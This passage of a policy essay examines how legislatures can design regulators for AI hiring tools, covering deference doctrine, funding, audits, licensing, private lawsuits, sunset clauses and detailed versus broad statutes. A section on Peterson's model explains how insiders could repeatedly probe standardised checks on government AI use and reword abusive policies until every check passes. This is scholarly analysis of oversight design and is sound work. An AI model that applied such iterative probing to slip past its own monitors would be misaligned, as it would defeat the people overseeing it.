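*Loper Bright* and SCHUFA don't contradict each other, because *Loper Bright* determines who interprets a statute and SCHUFA is one court's interpretation of one. In SCHUFA, the regulator had been passive and the judges made the law cover more. A US court without a duty to defer could do the same when an agency reads its statute too narrowly, so *Loper Bright* is not necessarily the defeat for regulation it is often described as. But the court might instead read "solely" literally, which would make the law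 cover less.

### Appointments, dismissals and money

A legislature can give a regulator's leaders long terms, spread the appointments among several politicians and forbid dismissal without good reason. As Horn and Shepsle argued, this protects the regulator from later politicians but gives its staff more freedom. Since *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer protect the heads of most federal regulators from dismissal, but states and other countries still can if their constitutions allow it. California's voters divided the appointments but allowed dismissal at will.

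Protecting a regulator's leaders from dismissal achieves little if politicians can remove the experts below them. Caputo notes that in February 2026 the US government created a category of career officials whom it can dismiss at will. Caputo also cites research by Nicholas Bednar that finds a correlation between agencies' independence and their capability, but this may be because politicians prefer to give independence to agencies that are already competent.

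A guaranteed minimum budget that legislators can top up each year seems a safer way to fund the regulator than a fee. Guaranteed money protects the regulator from budget cuts that few people would notice, but a fixed sum can become too small as the work grows. Income from a fee would grow with the work. If employers paid 50 cents for each applicant they scored by software, ten million scored applications would bring in $5 million, and the budget would triple if scoring tripled. But the regulator would then have a financial reason to want more scoring, and legislators would lose their easiest way to punish it for doing too little.

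### Staff and access

*Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and talent in AI governance, argues that governments need more technical experts of their own to set priorities, turn them into workable rules and enforce them. Such experts are scarce in government. Guha and colleagues cite figures showing that fewer than 1% of people who completed a doctorate in AI in 2022 went into public service. They consider a shared office of experts for all agencies, but warn that agencies may ignore it if consulting it is optional, and that making consultation compulsory may cause resentment and slow the work. New York's experience supports the first concern, since its consumer department did not consult the available city technology office on enforcement.

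In-house experts make a regulator less dependent on what companies tell it, which reduces the risk of capture. They also widen the gap between what the regulator knows and what legislators know, and the regulator can use that gap to follow its own preferences.

Experts also need access to the systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommends "black-box" access as the minimum, which lets an auditor submit any input and see the output while the vendor keeps its code secret. An auditor of a hiring tool could submit 1,000 invented CVs twice, changing only the names, compare the scores, and repeat the test after every update. The method can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

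To enforce a law with a human-involvement threshold, a regulator needs access to the employer's records of which files staff opened, when, and for how long, as well as to the software. The records matter more for this purpose because testing the tool shows how it scores applicants, but not what the recruiter does with the scores. A legislature that grants access only to the software leaves the regulator unable to check the threshold.

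The same paper compares an audit to a statistical test, in which someone must bear the burden of proof. Suppose a tool passes 15 of 30 men and 11 of 30 women. The women's pass rate is 0.73 times the men's, below the usual warning level of 0.8, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The tool passes the audit if the law presumes it fair until the data prove otherwise, and fails if the vendor must prove it fair. A statute that requires an audit without assigning the burden of proof leaves an important policy choice to the regulator or even the auditor.

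### Disclosure, registration, licensing and audits

Guha and colleagues examine four common proposals for regulating AI. They ask whether anyone knows how to comply with each one and whether any public body has the staff and powers to enforce it. They find problems with all four.

| Proposal | Technical obstacle | Institutional obstacle | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the public | Researchers have no agreed way to explain a model's individual outputs | Somebody must check that the information is true | Developers choose simpler but less accurate models |
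| Registration with the government | A model's size may be a poor guide to its risk, and later changes can add abilities | Agencies must process many filings and catch evasion | Independent evaluation becomes harder |
| Licensing before use | Experts disagree on standards that would suit every use | An agency must set criteria and judge applications | Large firms cope better than small ones |
| Audits | Measures of fairness differ and can conflict | Auditors may depend on the firms they audit | Costs weigh most on small firms |

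They also warn that rules can miss the harm they are aimed at. Disclosure is the cheapest of the four, but it works best when someone can use the information. Companies that sell shares must publish accounts, which professional analysts read, and shareholders can sue over false ones, whereas rejected job applicants have no analysts to interpret what an employer discloses. Disclosure can even backfire. In several studies, advisers who revealed a conflict of interest went on to give more biased advice, and their clients felt less comfortable rejecting it.

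Licensing gives a regulator the most control, since a product stays off the market until the regulator approves it. But Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that setting up a licensing system would take months, if not years, and could concentrate the market in a few rich firms. Those firms would then be the regulator's main source of information, which would make capture more likely.

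Audits depend on standards, which can take years to develop. US researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and the first standard for it came out in 1986. Detailed standards do seem to help. Guha and colleagues cite a study of Belgian financial audits in which stricter rules reduced errors and made auditors more independent. They favour independent audits of AI, with a public body to supervise the auditors and perhaps a common fund to pay them, so that auditors don't need to please the firms they examine. Rotating auditors is another safeguard, and the EU's Digital Services Act limits how many years in a row an auditor can examine the same online platform.

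They also recommend incident reports, in which firms tell the government when something has gone wrong. These can show a regulator that its rules no longer fit the technology, which limits policy drift. Incident reports suit some tools better than others. A hospital will usually notice if a sepsis alarm misses a dying patient, but bias in a hiring tool appears only when somebody compares thousands of rejections. Regular statistics would be more useful for hiring tools.

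Recent state laws combine several of these methods, but they apply to developers of the most advanced AI models rather than to employers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and adds annual independent audits from 2028, as National Law Review explains. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Starting audits later, as Illinois does, makes sense because auditors and the state will have a year or more to learn what to look for, whereas New York City required audits before anyone had agreed on what a good audit was.

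President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary system for testing advanced models and said it should not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The Hoover Institution describes the order as a reduced version of a draft that the president withdrew. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. If so, the government is licensing models without the published criteria that would let a legislature or a court check its decisions.

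### Checks that a successor inherits

Standard checks and good records usually make officials easier to supervise. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) presents a model in which the same checks and records can later help a government that wants to abuse its power. The model covers governments' own use of AI, such as processing cases in a benefits office, not the regulation of private hiring tools.

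Officials can't simply trust an AI system's output, so they use tests to pass or flag each proposed action. Stable tests and full records make open lawbreaking easy to detect. But a new government that wants to turn an agency against its opponents can submit a policy, see which parts the tests flag, and reword them until everything passes. If people did the agency's work, the government would have to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist.

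In the model, a hostile successor can therefore succeed in two ways, by open abuse or by abuse that passes every check:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − chance by open abuse) × (1 − chance by abuse that passes)

More standardisation reduces the first chance, quickly to begin with and then more slowly. It raises the second, and raises it faster the more widely the government uses AI. The numbers below are invented but fit the model.

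| Standardisation | Success by open abuse | Success by abuse that passes, wide use of AI | Total, wide use | Total, limited use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 12.5% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Full | 0% | 33% | 33% | 10% |

With limited use of AI, more standardisation always helps here. With wide use, the first half of the reform cuts the risk from 50% to 28%, but the second half raises it to 33%.

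Records that outsiders can inspect reduce the risk, so Peterson does not conclude that governments should keep worse records. The danger comes from predictable tests that insiders can try repeatedly. Governments could limit how many times insiders can try a test, separate the people who run the checks from those who carry out the policy, and let courts reverse abuses quickly. They should build these protections early, because a later, well-meaning government may find it too expensive to undo the system completely.

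The argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the effect. Peterson concedes that the effect weakens, and may disappear, if clearer rules also remove enough of the grey areas that a hostile government would exploit. The argument would apply to a regulator that oversees hiring tools and uses AI to decide which employers to investigate. A new head of the regulator could adjust the criteria until the system stopped flagging a favoured industry, and every decision would still be properly documented.

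### Complaints and private lawsuits

The New York audit showed that a complaints system achieves little when applicants don't know they have grounds to complain. The legislature must therefore first require notices to applicants, then decide whether applicants can go to court themselves.

Private lawsuits continue when a regulator's new head loses interest or its budget shrinks, so they guard against both coalitional drift and lost capacity. But they are of little use if the law compensates only proven losses. If 10 of 1,000 applicants get an interview, a typical rejected applicant has lost perhaps a 1% chance of one, which is hardly worth a lawyer's time. A fixed sum of $500 for each applicant whom the employer failed to notify would come to $475,000 for 950 people, enough to attract lawyers and worry an employer. It would also encourage lawsuits over trivial mistakes in the wording of notices,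 and judges would develop the law from whichever cases were profitable to bring.

Colorado's 2026 act gives private lawsuits a limited role. Applicants can't sue for a breach of the act itself, but it sets out how courts should divide the blame between developers and deployers when somebody sues under the state's discrimination law. National Law Review expects this to make documentation and contracts between the two central to compliance. Employers may therefore keep good records even if the attorney general doesn't enforce the act.

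### Deadlines, reviews and sunset clauses

A deadline is meant to make a regulator write its rules while the politicians who passed the law are still in office. A deadline alone is weak, since California's agency missed its deadline by more than three years and the EU's standards bodies missed theirs twice. It is stronger if the statute includes a default rule that takes effect when the regulator is late. Firms that dislike the default then have a reason to help the regulator finish, but firms that like it have a reason to cause delay, so the default should be one that few firms would want to keep.

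Reviews at fixed intervals help against policy drift, but only if the regulator can act on them. In Caputo's example, US officials needed three years to change one number in an air quality standard, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction. A legislature that wants regular updates could let the regulator adjust specified numbers by a shorter procedure, within limits set by statute.

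A sunset clause, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, limits policy drift by forcing them to review the law. But it also lets one chamber end the law by doing nothing, as with Colorado's expiring rules. Legislators could instead put the expiry date on exemptions. Firms that benefit from the exemptions would have to show every few years that they still deserve them, while the protections for applicants stayed in force. None of the cases tests this approach, and firms would no doubt lobby hard at each renewal.

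### The case against broad discretion

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislatures should do much less. In Dickinson's account, people have met new technologies from the printing press to the lift with excitement, then fear, then hasty laws. Regulators can't foresee how a technology will develop, so they write rules before anyone understands the problems. Large companies have more at stake than members of the public and are better organised, so they shape the rules. Officials with broad powers can also enforce the rules selectively, against firms or people they dislike. Because rulemaking is slow, agencies turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which nobody voted for and few people can contest. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law on fraud, contracts and negligence, which judges develop case by case.

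Several of the cases support the complaint about discretion. The Federal Trade Commission used the same statute to demand checks for bias under one president and to threaten firms that adjust for bias under the next. The FDA changed its policy on risk scores without first asking for comments.

But the Commission's statute is a good example of general law. Congress wrote it long before computers, and its breadth made the reversal possible. A narrow law on hiring tools would have left the commissioners less room to change course. Courts, as Dickinson could answer, are bound by precedent and commissioners are not, but a judge can't rule on a rejection that nobody contests, and most applicants never learn that software rejected them. General law probably works well for visible injuries, such as a crash or a fraud. For hiring tools, it would need at least a duty to notify applicants, which would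 itself be a new law about a technology.

### The same mandate in two versions

Suppose a legislature wants employers to test hiring software for bias and to offer rejected applicants a human review. Its drafters write two versions.

- *Detailed:* An employer that uses a numerical score to rank or reject applicants must have the tool audited every year. It must stop using the tool if any group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest group's. It must offer a human review to every rejected applicant whose file nobody has read.
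- *Broad:* An employer whose software plays a significant part in choosing between applicants must take reasonable steps to prevent unfair outcomes and must offer meaningful human review. The regulator may define these terms by rule.

Both versions have the same regulator and the same fines, and neither lets applicants sue. At first, the regulator interprets the broad version generously. If a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 1,000 scored files, the other 950 applicants can demand a review under either version.

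Then a new head takes over who thinks the law burdens business. Under the detailed version, the head can't change who is covered and can only stop bringing cases. This will be visible in the annual figures, and the next head can start again immediately. Under the broad version, the head can adopt a rule that software plays no "significant part" if a person chooses the final interviewees. All 950 applicants would then lose their right to a review. Because the statute expressly lets the regulator define the term, even a court that follows *Loper Bright* may uphold the rule. A later head who disagrees would need another rulemaking to reverse it.

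Suppose instead that the head is friendly but the budget is halved. Before the cut, the regulator had 1,000 working days a year to supervise 5,000 employers. Checking one employer takes two days under the detailed version, because staff mostly compare figures. It takes five days under the broad version, because staff must judge what was reasonable. Compliance costs an employer $3,000 a year, and the fine is $100,000.

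| | Detailed version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Employers checked each year, full budget | 500 (10%) | 200 (4%) |
| Expected fine for breaking the law | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Employers checked each year, half budget | 250 (5%) | 100 (2%) |
| Expected fine for breaking the law | $5,000 | $2,000 |

With the full budget, an employer that cares only about money complies with both versions. After the cut, it still complies with the detailed one but ignores the broad one, because $2,000 is less than the cost of complying.

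The third test is a new kind of tool. A chatbot interviews all 1,000 applicants and writes a paragraph about each, and the recruiter reads the full files of the 50 who sound best. The chatbot gives no numerical score, so the detailed version doesn't apply and the other 950 applicants have no rights under it. Vendors would also have a reason to remove the scores from existing products. Under the broad version, the regulator can treat the chatbot as playing a significant part in the decision.

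The detailed statute therefore holds up better under a hostile agency head or a budget cut, and the broad one holds up better as technology changes. The choice depends on which of these the legislature expects. Hiring software changes quickly, but elections that could bring in a hostile head are also frequent, and a friendly legislature can at least amend an outdated detailed statute.

A mixed version would keep the detailed duties as a minimum, let the regulator add new kinds of tool but not remove any, and let applicants sue for a fixed sum if an employer ignores a clear duty such as the annual audit. A hostile head of the regulator could then neither narrow the law nor stop all enforcement. It would still fail if the chatbot appeared while a hostile head was in charge, because the head would decline to add it to the law.

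It would also lock in the drafters' mistakes, and the 80% test may be one of them. Guha and colleagues note that developers often meet that test by discarding any information closely linked to race or sex, which can include the best predictor of job performance. If that happened on a large scale, the regulator could see the problem in its own data but would have no power to relax the test.
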